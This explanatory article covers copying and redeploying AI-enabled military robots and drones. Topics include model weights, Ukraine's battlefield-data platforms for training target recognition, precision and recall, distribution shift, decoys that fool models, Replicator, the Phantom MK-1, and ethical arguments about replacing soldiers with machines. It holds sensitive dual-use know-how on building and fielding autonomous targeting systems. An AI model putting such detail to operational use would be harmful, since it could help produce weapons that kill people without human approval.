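# Copying and Redeploying AI Soldiers, and the Risks of Mass-Replicated Military AI

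## What does it mean to copy an AI soldier and send it back?

An AI soldier is an armed machine, of any shape, whose software does part of a combatant's work: driving, watching, recognising targets, aiming and, in some designs, deciding when to fire. The term implies nothing about whether the machine has a mind. Most of these machines are flying drones or small vehicles on wheels or tracks, and a few companies are trying to build them with legs and hands. Unlike a human soldier's skill, an AI soldier's software can outlast its body, because people can save it, install it in other machines and return it to the fighting.

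The DevDroid TW 12.7, a Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun, makes a useful example. According to the Ukrainian news report *Україна випробовує гуманоїдних роботів Phantom MK-1*, one of these robots went out on combat duty over 45 days in place of infantry and fired on Russian troops who tried to break through. Suppose that a drone had destroyed it on the forty-sixth day. The chassis, gun, battery and cameras would be gone. So would anything that the robot had stored on board and never sent, such as its last minutes of video. Earlier mission logs would survive if someone had already downloaded them. The software would survive too, provided the developer kept a master copy. So would the operators, who ran the robot from a distance, and for this machine that matters a good deal: much of its skill at holding a position was theirs. An AI soldier that did more for itself would carry more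 of its skill in the file. (Whether the machine itself could lose anything is a separate, philosophical question.)

If the storage in a wrecked robot is still readable, the enemy may also end up with a copy of its software. The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a reprint of a TIME cover story with local additions, describes captured drones as a significant source of sensitive data.

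### Who decides to fire

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The person who activates it may therefore not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews points out in an explainer on the Geneva weapons talks. The definition is based on what the weapon does, so it doesn't match popular ideas of AI weapons well. A drone that a pilot steers onto its target is not autonomous, even if its camera is sophisticated, while a weapon that fires whenever a sensor reading matches a fixed profile can be autonomous without any AI.

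Militaries and lawyers classify the human role by how directly a person controls each attack. With a human in the loop, the system can identify a target, but a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks on its own while a person watches and can veto. With a human out of the loop, no one approves attacks or is in a position to veto them. Under the definition above, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons are both autonomous.

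Some Ukrainian quadcopters can switch mid-flight from human control to attacking soldiers with no human in the loop if jamming cuts the radio link, The Independent (Uganda) reports. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses this "last mile targeting" separately from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another. Scout AI, a Californian company, claims to have demonstrated the more autonomous kind. It says that in a February 2026 test, its staff told the software where an enemy vehicle had last been seen, and seven AI agents (programs that plan and act on their own initiative) sent out ground and air vehicles to find and neutralise it without further human intervention. Anews cautions that in actual fighting, public information does not always establish how far people were involved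 in a particular attack.

### Training and model weights

Older military software mostly followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Wood and colleagues describe a shift from such rules to training on data in decision-support systems, the programs that help staffs sort intelligence and weigh options. The image recognition in an armed robot is developed in much the same way.

The developer starts with a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. It turns an input, say the brightness values in a camera image, into an output, say the probability that the image contains a tank. The adjustable numbers in that chain are the weights. They start out more or less random, so the first answers are worthless. The developer then feeds in images that people have labelled, measures the error L between the network's answer and the label, and calculates how L would change if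 each weight w rose a little. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η (eta) sets the size of the step. After many steps, the network gives good answers on images like those it trained on, and the developer saves the numbers, called the model weights, in a file. The weights determine how the system behaves.

A model's behaviour is spread across all the weights in its file, with no single line that reads "fire at trucks", so an engineer can copy the model perfectly without being able to explain it. Running a model doesn't change its weights unless someone has built the system to update them. The Independent (Uganda) warns that an AI may drift from its original constraints as it "learns" in the field. That can happen if the system keeps updating or its developers retrain it, but a robot with fixed weights runs the same model on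 its hundredth patrol as on its first.

A copy here means one machine or running program that uses the same model weights as others. Two copies can still hold different maps, target lists and logs, so an AI soldier that is copied and sent back may have different memories and act differently because of them. The weights also need sensors that resemble the ones in the training data, and ordinary code that turns the model's outputs into motor commands.

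### What people call replication and redeployment

The word "replication" covers several activities with very different costs. Building more bodies takes a factory, and each robot needs its own motors, battery and gun. Installing one model in many bodies means copying a file, which costs very little per machine and gives them all the same behavior and blind spots. A robot company's production target refers to bodies, even when the company describes them as an army in its publicity.

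Retraining a model on combat records produces new weights, so the result is a successor to the old model rather than a copy. In self-replication, a program transfers its own files to another computer and starts itself there, without a person doing the copying. Press accounts of the armed robots in Ukraine do not describe self-replication, and a program that copied itself would still need a body before it could fight. Used alone, "replication" means both building and installing, done by people.

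Redeployment means returning a system to combat after use. That, too, can mean several things:

- A crew repairs or recharges a machine and sends it back to the same place. The DevDroid's 45 days of duty come closest to this: one robot, the same sector, many trips.
- An army puts an old model into a new body, because the first was destroyed or a better one came out. The weights are identical, but the camera may sit higher and the arms may weigh more, and the model's judgement of distance or balance can suffer.
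- A working machine moves to another theatre. A model that learned to recognise vehicles in Ukrainian winter fields may do badly in a desert town. Engineers call such a difference between training conditions and real ones distribution shift, and it can make a model fail though nobody has altered it.
- The machine gets a new task, as when a cargo carrier receives a gun. Theatre and task can change together. Foundation, an American robot maker that sent humanoids to Ukraine as scouts, has also talked with the US Department of Homeland Security about patrols on the southern border.

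Tests run before a first deployment are still a fair guide to how a repaired machine will behave in the same sector, but a poor guide to how a porter reassigned as a guard will behave, even if its weights are unchanged.

### The Phantom MK-1

The press most often uses the term "AI soldier" for the Phantom MK-1, a humanoid robot made by Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company founded in April 2024. It is about 1.75 metres tall, weighs 80 kilograms and costs roughly $150,000, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, helps turn instructions into movements, and human operators can supervise the robot or take over by remote control. Published payload figures range from 20 to 40 kilograms, so the specifications may not be reliable.

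In February 2026 Foundation delivered two Phantom humanoid robots to Ukraine, initially to support reconnaissance at the front, according to Levytska's *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, which cites TIME. The two robots did scouting and carrying, though TIME's story opens with a Phantom brandishing a pistol and a shotgun. The Next Web wrote that spring that no humanoid robot had fired a weapon in a conflict and that a test in Ukraine was not a combat deployment. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the trials showed the robots needed stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to get up by themselves after a fall. Phantoms also collapsed more than once while TIME was visiting the company's headquarters.

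The $24 million in Pentagon contracts that much of the coverage attributes to Foundation is for research, and The Next Web notes that it includes no production order. The money comes from multiple contracts, though some coverage describes a single, newly signed deal. IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal* reports that Foundation inherited several of the contracts when it bought Boardwalk Robotics in late 2024, and cites WIRED's finding that others came through a partner, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. The Phantom MK-1 was developed from a Boardwalk robot called Alex.

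That makes the production targets hard to believe. Foundation planned 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027, on total funding of about $21 million. In Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups*, chief executive Sankaet Pathak gave a slower timetable: "validate this year and scale next year". By his count, the company had rolled out around ten robots by September 2026, about a thousandth of that year's target (Tangermann, 2026, *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*). Making 10,000 copies of the Phantom's model would be easy, but Foundation lacks the robots to run them.

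Foundation says that a human will keep the final decision on any use of force. It also wants to "reduce teleoperation needs over time". The Next Web sees a tension between these aims, although a robot can walk unaided and still wait for permission to shoot. But the promise of human control is company policy, and a later customer or a software update could remove it. Pathak has argued that a robot sent first into a building must be "deadly", because enemies will not expose themselves to a docile one. InternetUA adds that the firm has not ruled out armed versions if the US military asks for them, though its defence work currently focuses on logistics.

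By late November 2026 Foundation had unveiled a successor, the Phantom MK2, which is protected against rain and dust and can carry 91 kilograms. The company says its new control system may need only 60 human demonstrations to learn an operation. Initial production is due to begin in early 2027, but the firm may not survive until then. *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance*, an IBTimes UK article relaying CNBC's reporting, says employees were last paid on 15 October and learned on 20 November that their health insurance had ended.

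### Ground robots in Ukraine

Simpler machines do the work the Phantom is advertised for. Ukraine carried out 7,495 robot missions in January 2026, according to Newsbomb's *Η Ουκρανία αναπτύσσει τα πρώτα πολεμικά ρομπότ στην ιστορία*, a Greek report that credits the Ukrainian state outlet United24. Most of the missions delivered ammunition, weapons and other supplies, though some of the robots carried machine guns or explosives. The office of the President of Ukraine later reported more than 22,000 missions in three months, which The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* identifies as the first three months of 2026. That averages about 7,300 a month, close to the January figure, which suggests heavy, steady use throughout the quarter.

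These are the government's own figures, and they count trips. One robot may make fifty trips while another is lost on its first, so the totals are a better measure of redeployment, in the simplest sense of sending the same robot out again, than of replication. They don't show how many robots Ukraine has built or how many run the same model.

On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. He said the Russian soldiers there had surrendered and that Ukraine had suffered no losses in the operation.

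Zelensky's "for the first time" is doubtful. NV's *Ukrainian brigade stages first-ever successful robot-only offensive* (2025) reported that Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade had announced much the same feat nine months earlier. In that account, explosive ground robots and first-person-view drones (which a pilot steers through an onboard camera) hit Russian fortifications in Kharkiv region. Another robot then approached a wrecked dugout, and the soldiers inside surrendered before it could explode. Zelensky did not say which operation he meant, but 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests he may have meant one by the National Guard's Khartiya brigade. Experts interviewed for The Moscow Times's *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) thought the statement was mainly a public-relations move, though they did not dismiss the growing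 role of unmanned systems.

The claim that the position was taken "without infantry" is easier to believe, but soldiers could still have operated the robots remotely. UNITED24 Media's *For the First Time, Ukrainian Unmanned Systems Capture Russian Position* includes a training photo of soldiers controlling a Rys Pro ground robot with a remote-controlled machine-gun turret, and The Decoder lists the Rys among the robots involved. Nothing in Zelensky's statement suggests that software chose the targets. The claim is therefore evidence that remote operators can capture a position, but it offers little evidence about autonomous weapons. After such an assault, Ukraine can most easily copy the vehicle design and the trained crew's methods.

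Robots also fight beside infantry. In footage released on 1 June 2026, Ukraine's 115th Mechanized Brigade showed a ground robot helping to clear the village of Novoplatonivka. But an assault-and-search group of Ukrainian soldiers eliminated the Russian infantry there, according to Litnarovych in *Russia Claimed Novoplatonivka. Ukraine Sent in a Ground Robot*.

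## How are military AI systems copied, and how many have been built?

Much of the skill in operating Ukraine's remotely controlled ground robots still comes from their human crews, who can't be copied. Armies today copy models that do a narrower task, target recognition, which means finding a tank, a gun or a person in a camera image. Ukraine is a good place to follow such a model from raw video to finished fleet, because its government runs much of the process through two shared platforms and publishes figures for both.

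The first, Avengers Labs, holds labelled combat images that companies use to train their own models. It was developed by the team behind DELTA, the Ukrainian military's system for sharing maps and drone video. The second, Brave1 Dataroom, is a secure workspace that the government's defence technology cluster, Brave1, created with the American data company Palantir. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported that the Dataroom opened in January 2026 with one urgent job, to help interceptor drones recognise Shahed-type drones, the long-range propeller craft that Russia crashes into Ukrainian targets.

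### From combat video to a tested model

Raw video is plentiful. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, pools the feeds of more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, called the archive "experience which can be turned into mathematics". It held two million hours of video by the end of 2024, according to *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

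Before that can happen, someone has to label the images, typically by drawing a box around each object and naming it. Avengers Labs has 5 million labelled frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most came through DELTA, and they cover tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Some press accounts call the frames videos, including УНІАН's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a summary of a New York Times report. The ministry runs the platform, so its count of frames is the better one to use. At 30 frames a second, five million frames would last about 46 hours, compared with OCHI's two million hours, which suggests that labelled images are far scarcer than footage.

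A company then chooses what its weapon should find. The categories can be as specific as tanks in winter or trucks at night, and a typical selection contains thousands or tens of thousands of images, УНІАН reports. The company trains its model in a "sandbox", an isolated computer system where the model can use Ukraine's footage but the company can't download it. The finished model, which retains what it learned from the images, leaves the sandbox as a file that anyone who has it can copy.

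Before that, the developer should test the model on labelled images that played no part in its training. Two kinds of mistake matter: false alarms, where the model marks something that isn't a target, and misses, where it fails to mark something that is. Engineers usually report them through two ratios:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real targets present

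A developer can trade precision against recall by changing how confident the model must be before it reports a tank. Lowering that threshold from 80 percent to 40 raises recall and usually lowers precision.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that an automated system trained on Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no precision figure alongside this recall figure, so it is unclear how many of the system's detections are false. The 70 percent figure also applies to software that analyses video inside DELTA, and a smaller model aboard a drone could do worse.

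A company executive told the New York Times that errors during training ran below 5 percent. Слово и дело's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026) describes this as a false-positive rate, while УНІАН's wording could include misses. Even a false-positive rate can be read in two ways. Suppose the rate is 5 percent and a drone's camera passes over 1,000 vehicles, ten of them tanks. The rate could mean that one alarm in twenty is wrong, in which case the model is doing very well. It could also mean that the model raises an alarm at one in twenty of the 990 other vehicles, which would produce about 50 false alarms and at most ten true ones.

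### Shrinking the model and fitting it to a fleet

A model that runs well in a data centre is usually too large for a small drone. The developer can train a smaller network from the start, delete weights that contribute little, or store each weight with fewer bits. A network of ten million weights takes up 40 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and 10 megabytes at 8 bits.

All of these tend to reduce accuracy. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study by a former US Army aviation officer, reports that the best object detectors for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that reason about a whole scene fare worse, because on a drone they take far longer to reach a decision than a battle allows. The fleet runs the shrunken model, so a good score for the original is weak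 evidence of how the weapon will perform unless someone repeats the tests on the shrunken version.

Ukrainian developers mostly start with small models trained on small datasets for cheap chips, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank study based on dozens of interviews. Companies sell the software in a module, which is a compact chip with the model already loaded, sometimes with its own camera. The same kind of module fits a small first-person-view drone, a long-range strike drone or a gun turret on a ground robot. Steckler reports that one Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, charges $300 per drone for its version. For each module, someone has to copy the file, connect the module to the drone's controls and check that the camera works as the software assumes.

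Some weapons let soldiers choose from the target categories used in training. УНІАН describes a soldier choosing "tanks" from a list and launching the drone, which then searches by itself. The Ministry of Defence says that models trained on Avengers data are commonly used in two ways. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself through the last stretch. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, detects a target without help and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic lets it strike without human approval, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Both uses could run on identical weights and differ only in the ordinary code around them, so counting the copies of a model would not show how many autonomous weapons exist.

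Fresh footage then goes back through DELTA for the next round of labelling and retraining. The ministry removes identifying details and delays the release to protect troops still fighting. Each retrained model has to be installed on the drones already at the front and in storage, and any drone that misses the update will fly with the old weights.

The surviving footage is also unrepresentative. A one-way attack drone destroys its own storage, so only what it transmitted survives. It transmits nothing when jamming cuts the link, which may be exactly when the model was steering. Steckler adds that crews have lowered the resolution of transmitted images to avoid detection, so even the video that arrives can be poorer than what the onboard camera recorded. Reconnaissance drones watching from a distance can fill some of the gap, though from a different height and angle.

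### Who trains on Ukraine's data

More than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on Avengers Labs by September 2026, and three of the resulting products were in use at the front, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026), which cites the Ministry of Defence. The number of products in use is a better measure of what Avengers Labs has achieved so far than the number of companies using it. More than 100 Ukrainian companies were using Brave1 Dataroom by June, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Some companies may use both platforms, so adding the two counts could count them twice.

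Ukraine began opening its battlefield data to allies on 12 March 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said partners could train drone software on millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. Britain signed the first agreement with Ukraine for access to Avengers Labs on 24 August. A month later the British Ministry of Defence invited up to a dozen companies to bid for places, according to Livingstone's (2026) *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The ministry particularly wants models that keep working with a poor radio link or without satellite navigation. Denmark signed an agreement for its military AI centre in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents*.

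Ukraine charges nothing for access, but companies must license any software they develop with the data to the Ukrainian military. A model trained by a British firm could therefore end up in both British and Ukrainian drones.

Some footage is also available commercially. The American firm Enabled Intelligence offers half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video for training, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026).

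### What does not copy well

All these buyers are relying on data from one war. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, warned in the New York Times report that Ukrainian data may be less useful in conflicts with other weapons and vehicles.

This is distribution shift, the same problem that a model trained in Ukrainian winter fields would have in a desert town. How much harm it does depends on the mix of conditions, because a model's overall error rate is an average over them:

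error rate = Σ p(c) · e(c)

Here c is a condition, such as "snow, thermal camera, low altitude", p(c) is how often that condition occurs, and e(c) is the model's error rate when it does. Suppose a model misses 10 percent of tanks in summer and 50 percent in snow. If 90 percent of the test images are from summer and the rest show snow, the developer will report a miss rate of 14 percent. In a snowy January, the army will see a miss rate of 50 percent with the same weights. If the training images contain no snow, nobody will know e(c) for snow until winter.

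Several things change p(c) at once when a model moves:

- Sensors. A hot engine stands out in a thermal image, and a daylight camera may show only a dark shape. Brave1 Dataroom includes both kinds of image, taken in different weather and at different hours, for this reason.
- Terrain and height. Navigation software that compares the ground with satellite pictures works best on aircraft that fly high. Small drones near the ground have no equivalent reference, Steckler points out.
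- The enemy. Russian and Ukrainian forces deploy inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat.

Enemies are the hardest of these to prepare for, because they can study a weapon and change the conditions on purpose. US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an opponent's data. A trick that works on one copy may well work on the others, since they have the same weights.

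Steckler lists decoys among the obstacles to autonomy, while CSIS reports that AI software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive people. Both can be right at different times. A model trained on last month's plywood guns may identify them reliably and then fail on a new design, which fits CSIS's observation that the models need continuous updates. An expert quoted by УНІАН expects a Russian counter to AI drones to work only for a while, because the AI systems learn. They learn when people collect examples and retrain them, so how long the counter works depends on how quickly people do this.

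More data helps only to a degree. The driverless-car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, yet it still relies on remote staff to help the cars through difficult situations. Correcting one fault can also create another. Steckler notes that when researchers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, the vehicles learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often.

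The United States has a further difficulty in preparing for a war over Taiwan, because no such war has happened and there is no footage of one to train on. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, finds that intelligence from Chinese exercises isn't enough to train autonomous weapons for a large conflict, and proposes filling the gap with synthetic data. In one method, one neural network generates artificial images and another tries to tell them from real ones, until the fakes become convincing. But the fakes can only imitate the examples available, so they won't include a new Chinese decoy that no American has photographed.

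### What each copy costs

The economics of copying fit in one line:

average cost = F/n + b

The average cost per unit is F/n + b, where F is the cost of developing the system, n is the number built, and b is the cost of building one body. If development costs $10 million and each body costs $1,000, the average falls from $11,000 at 1,000 units, nearly all of it for development, to $1,100 at 100,000 units, nearly all of it for hardware. Copying the software to more units after that saves less than another $100 per unit, because the average can't fall below b.

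Distribution shift adds retraining costs to the initial payment F. If a developer retrains the model k times at a cost of R each time, the average cost becomes (F + kR)/n + b. Twenty retrainings at $500,000 each would double the software bill in the example, raising the average from $1,100 to $1,200 for the large fleet and from $11,000 to $21,000 for the small one. Constant retraining favours whoever has the most machines to spread the cost over, which is a good reason for a country to pool its data and invite allies to join.

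Onboard AI can lower the cost of each successful strike even when it makes each drone more expensive. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a $1,000 drone without it costs about $6,700 per success, while the same drone with a $300 module costs about $1,700. This calculation is rough, since CSIS also says that precision isn't very high and Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Even so, cutting the cost per success to about a quarter explains why Ukraine wants such modules on every frontline drone.

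### Replicator's promise and its deliveries

The best-known attempt to build such weapons in bulk is the US Replicator Initiative, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced on 28 August 2023. She promised multiple thousands of attritable autonomous systems, meaning machines cheap enough that commanders accept losing them, within 18 to 24 months. Companies made the drones to Pentagon orders, and nothing in the programme replicates itself, despite the name.

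By the deadline in August 2025, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones, according to Steckler. Most were AeroVironment Switchblades, flying munitions that had struggled in Ukraine and cost roughly $100,000 each. Most attritable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Pentagon was preparing for a war across the Pacific, where a short-range quadcopter would be of limited use. But copying software can't make a weapon cheap when each unit costs roughly $100,000.

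Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget line of its own, so its money came through the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and one office was responsible for the Switchblade's aircraft and another for its munition. The Belfer Center credits Replicator with significant progress, but its timeline stops in December 2024 and counts announcements and contracts. It also judged that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from being ready.

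Replicator has had several successors. Replicator 2, announced in September 2024, buys defences against small drones. A second batch of the original programme, unveiled that November, added more aircraft, sea drones and software for autonomy. The Pentagon later moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon's separate Drone Dominance Program, which began in late 2025, aims for hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. This target is for physical drones, and it could be met even if human pilots steer all of them.

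### How many drones, and how many choose their own targets

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, CSIS reports. That year its forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI enhancements, equal to about half a percent of that output. Both Ukraine and Russia now make millions of unmanned systems a year, mostly first-person-view drones, according to Steckler's August 2026 study.

The best available figure for Russia's larger attack drones comes from Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, who said in January 2026 that Russia could make more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000. At 400 a day, Russia would make about 146,000 in a year. Syrskyi has access to good intelligence but also has reasons to stress the threat, and his figure is an estimate of capacity, not a count of deliveries. China publishes no comparable total for its military drones. The Belfer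 Center expects China's industrial capacity, lower costs and strength in commercial drones to give it an advantage in an arms race.

None of these totals is a count of autonomous weapons. In December 2024, dozens of Ukrainian ground robots and flying drones attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, but people controlled them all remotely. Steckler describes the vast majority of drones in the war as "far from autonomous" and says even those with AI features need at least one pilot.

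The share of drones with some AI has grown since 2024. The Ukrainian ministry counted dozens of AI-based systems in use at the front by June 2026. This is a count of products, each of which might be in ten drones or ten thousand, and it includes navigation aids and software for sorting intelligence. The ministry says that new interceptors already destroy Shahed-type drones autonomously, and that one developer can automate 95 percent of the interception process. If the remaining 5 percent includes a person's approval to strike, that developer's interceptor is not an autonomous weapon.

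Most AI drones in use still require a person to confirm the target, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, another summary of the New York Times report. Russia and Ukraine have both used a limited number of fully autonomous attack drones, but there is no more precise public total. Their use seems to contradict Steckler's statement that every system needs a pilot, though he may be describing normal practice while the newspaper is describing exceptions. Fedorov, who has since left office, has set up an investment fund to bring a fully autonomous weapon to the battlefield in 2027, which suggests he sees the existing ones as experiments or partial solutions.

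### Motors, batteries and chips

A shortage of parts will limit governments that want many more such weapons long before software does. Steckler concludes that mass-producing autonomous drones in the United States would require replacing Chinese components for which no substitutes yet exist. China dominates the manufacture of the rare-earth magnets used in drone motors, for example. Ukraine has already faced this problem because China banned the sale of key drone parts and microelectronics to it. CSIS counts foreign export controls among the pressures that shaped Ukraine's drone industry.

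Chips and batteries limit how good each copy can be. The onboard computer and the propellers draw power from the same battery, so a larger AI model means less flying time or a heavier drone. Russian and Ukrainian drones have both carried Jetson processors from the American company Nvidia, and Russia gets them through grey-market suppliers. Export controls have evidently not stopped that trade, though they may make it slower and more expensive. Britain and Ukraine plan to explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots, according to the UK government announcement *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*.

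### Copying an enemy's weapon

States also copy each other's hardware. The clearest example is Iran's Shahed-136, a simple triangular drone with a propeller at the back and a warhead in the nose. Russia, which calls it the Geran-2, began firing Iranian-made ones at Ukraine in autumn 2022, then built its own factory in Tatarstan with Iranian help.

The United States made its own version of the Shahed without Iran's consent. Engineers studied a captured Shahed, and SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, developed a similar drone called LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System). US Central Command announced its first squadron of them in December 2025. At the end of February 2026, it said it had used them in combat for the first time, against Iran. Iran was meanwhile launching so many Shaheds that four Middle Eastern states asked Ukraine for specialists to help shoot them down.

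Russia and the United States mainly copied the airframe of Iran's Shahed drone and the way to build it cheaply. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates that people enter before launch, so it needs no target-recognition model and isn't an autonomous weapon. Later versions can differ, because the same airframe can hold a camera and a processor.

Software is harder to recover from a wreck than hardware. CSIS reports that opponents can reproduce a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption considerably slows their attempts to extract the AI. That protection isn't permanent, because a drone has to decrypt its own weights to use them, so an enemy who captures a working drone also has the equipment that decrypts the file.

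## Is it right to send copied machines to fight instead of people?

Ukraine already uses robots instead of soldiers to carry ammunition and hold positions, and cheap copies of their software could let armies do this on a much larger scale. The moral case for doing so starts from the idea that nobody should die doing a job a machine could do. Philosophers have developed this idea into arguments that hold only under certain conditions. Much of the dispute is about whether real robots meet those conditions, though some critics would object even if they did.

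### The case for sending machines

The best-known argument comes from a 2010 paper on remotely piloted aircraft by Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School. It rests on his "principle of unnecessary risk", which Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes in full. In outline:

1. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should not expose that person to lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't.
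2. Drones let a military carry out a just attack with far less risk to its own people and no significant loss of capability.
3. Using them does not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse.
4. So the military has a duty to use drones.

The duty covers only just actions, so an aggressor can't appeal to it. It also holds only "other things being equal", and Strawser thought the objections to fully autonomous weapons were strong enough to override it. According to The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), he limited his case to weapons with a human in or on the loop and recommended that Western nations ban developing fully autonomous ones.

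The philosopher Erich Riesen thinks Strawser's argument should go further, because soldiers also risk trauma and the guilt of having killed wrongly (*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blog of the APA, 2022). Even drone crews far from the battlefield can suffer both. A weapon that chose its own targets would spare them, and Riesen would favour using it in a just war if it obeyed the laws of war as well, on average, as weapons under direct human control. Blame for its mistakes would spread among designers, testers and regulators. Riesen thinks it is better for many people to feel a little guilt than for one person to feel a crushing amount. But spreading the guilt could also leave each of them with too little to make them careful.

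Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation and a former Marine, goes further. He told Campbell (2026), in *March of the Machines*, the TIME cover story on the Phantom, that there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". He argues that robots feel no fear or fatigue and would show more restraint than stressed young troops. LeBlanc's company sells the robots, and his slogan leaves out Strawser's conditions. This is a danger with conditional arguments generally, because a government can quote the conclusion without showing that the condition is met. Bertram (2012), in *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments*, simplified Strawser's claim to "if drones reduce civilian casualties, then their use is justified", and shared a critic's unease about arguing this way.

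Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, is more concerned with civilians than with soldiers. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* argues that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, mainly because a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits too long before firing on an approaching car may die, while a robot can wait until it is certain. Engineers can also build robots without anger or a desire for revenge, and robots need not twist new information to fit what they already expect, as people under stress often do. Arkin cites a 2006 US Surgeon General's report on troops in Iraq, in which about 10 percent of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated non-combatants. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. In the same report, 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent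 of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

The survey is good evidence that human soldiers could do better, but not that robots would. Arkin had tested his own prototype only in simulation. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he expects machines to outperform soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until they meet international standards. He also writes that there may be a "moral imperative" (LeBlanc's phrase) to use such machines, but only if they are first shown to protect civilians better.

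### What copying adds

Copying makes Arkin's cautious robot affordable. If a robot's skill existed only in that one machine, a commander would hesitate to let it hold fire and be shot. With the weights stored elsewhere, the army loses a body, and the replacement starts with the same skill. A human unit that loses its veterans gets recruits, and Arkin lists poor training and inexperience among the causes of war crimes. An army can also install the best model it has in every robot, whereas human units vary a great deal. (A bad model would spread just as easily.)

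Numbers matter most to a small country defending itself against a large one. It can't produce more adults of fighting age in a year, but it may be able to build more robots. If its cause is just, Strawser's principle supports sending them. But the attacker can copy its own software too, and a bigger economy can usually build more robots.

The supply of operators also limits the size of a robot army. A small state that needs one person to steer each robot will still run short of people, even if they work further from the front. To field a much larger force, it has to let each operator supervise many machines, and the easiest way to do that is to let the machines choose targets themselves. Wanting a large army therefore pushes a small state towards the fully autonomous weapons that Strawser excluded.

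### Does the machine replace a soldier?

Strawser's argument depends on the assumption that a person would otherwise have been sent. This fits Ukraine's supply robots well, because troops at the front need food and ammunition whether a person or a robot delivers them. The assumption does not always hold for attacks. Olsthoorn notes that drones may kill fewer civilians than manned aircraft would on the same mission, but that governments also use drones where they would not send manned aircraft, as in targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen. Those strikes cause more civilian deaths than not attacking would.

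The total depends on two numbers:

civilian deaths = number of attacks × average civilian deaths per attack

Suppose soldiers raid 20 houses a month and kill one civilian for every ten raids, or two in total. Robots would kill half as many per raid, but if the army raids 60 houses a month because it no longer fears losing soldiers, they would kill three civilians.

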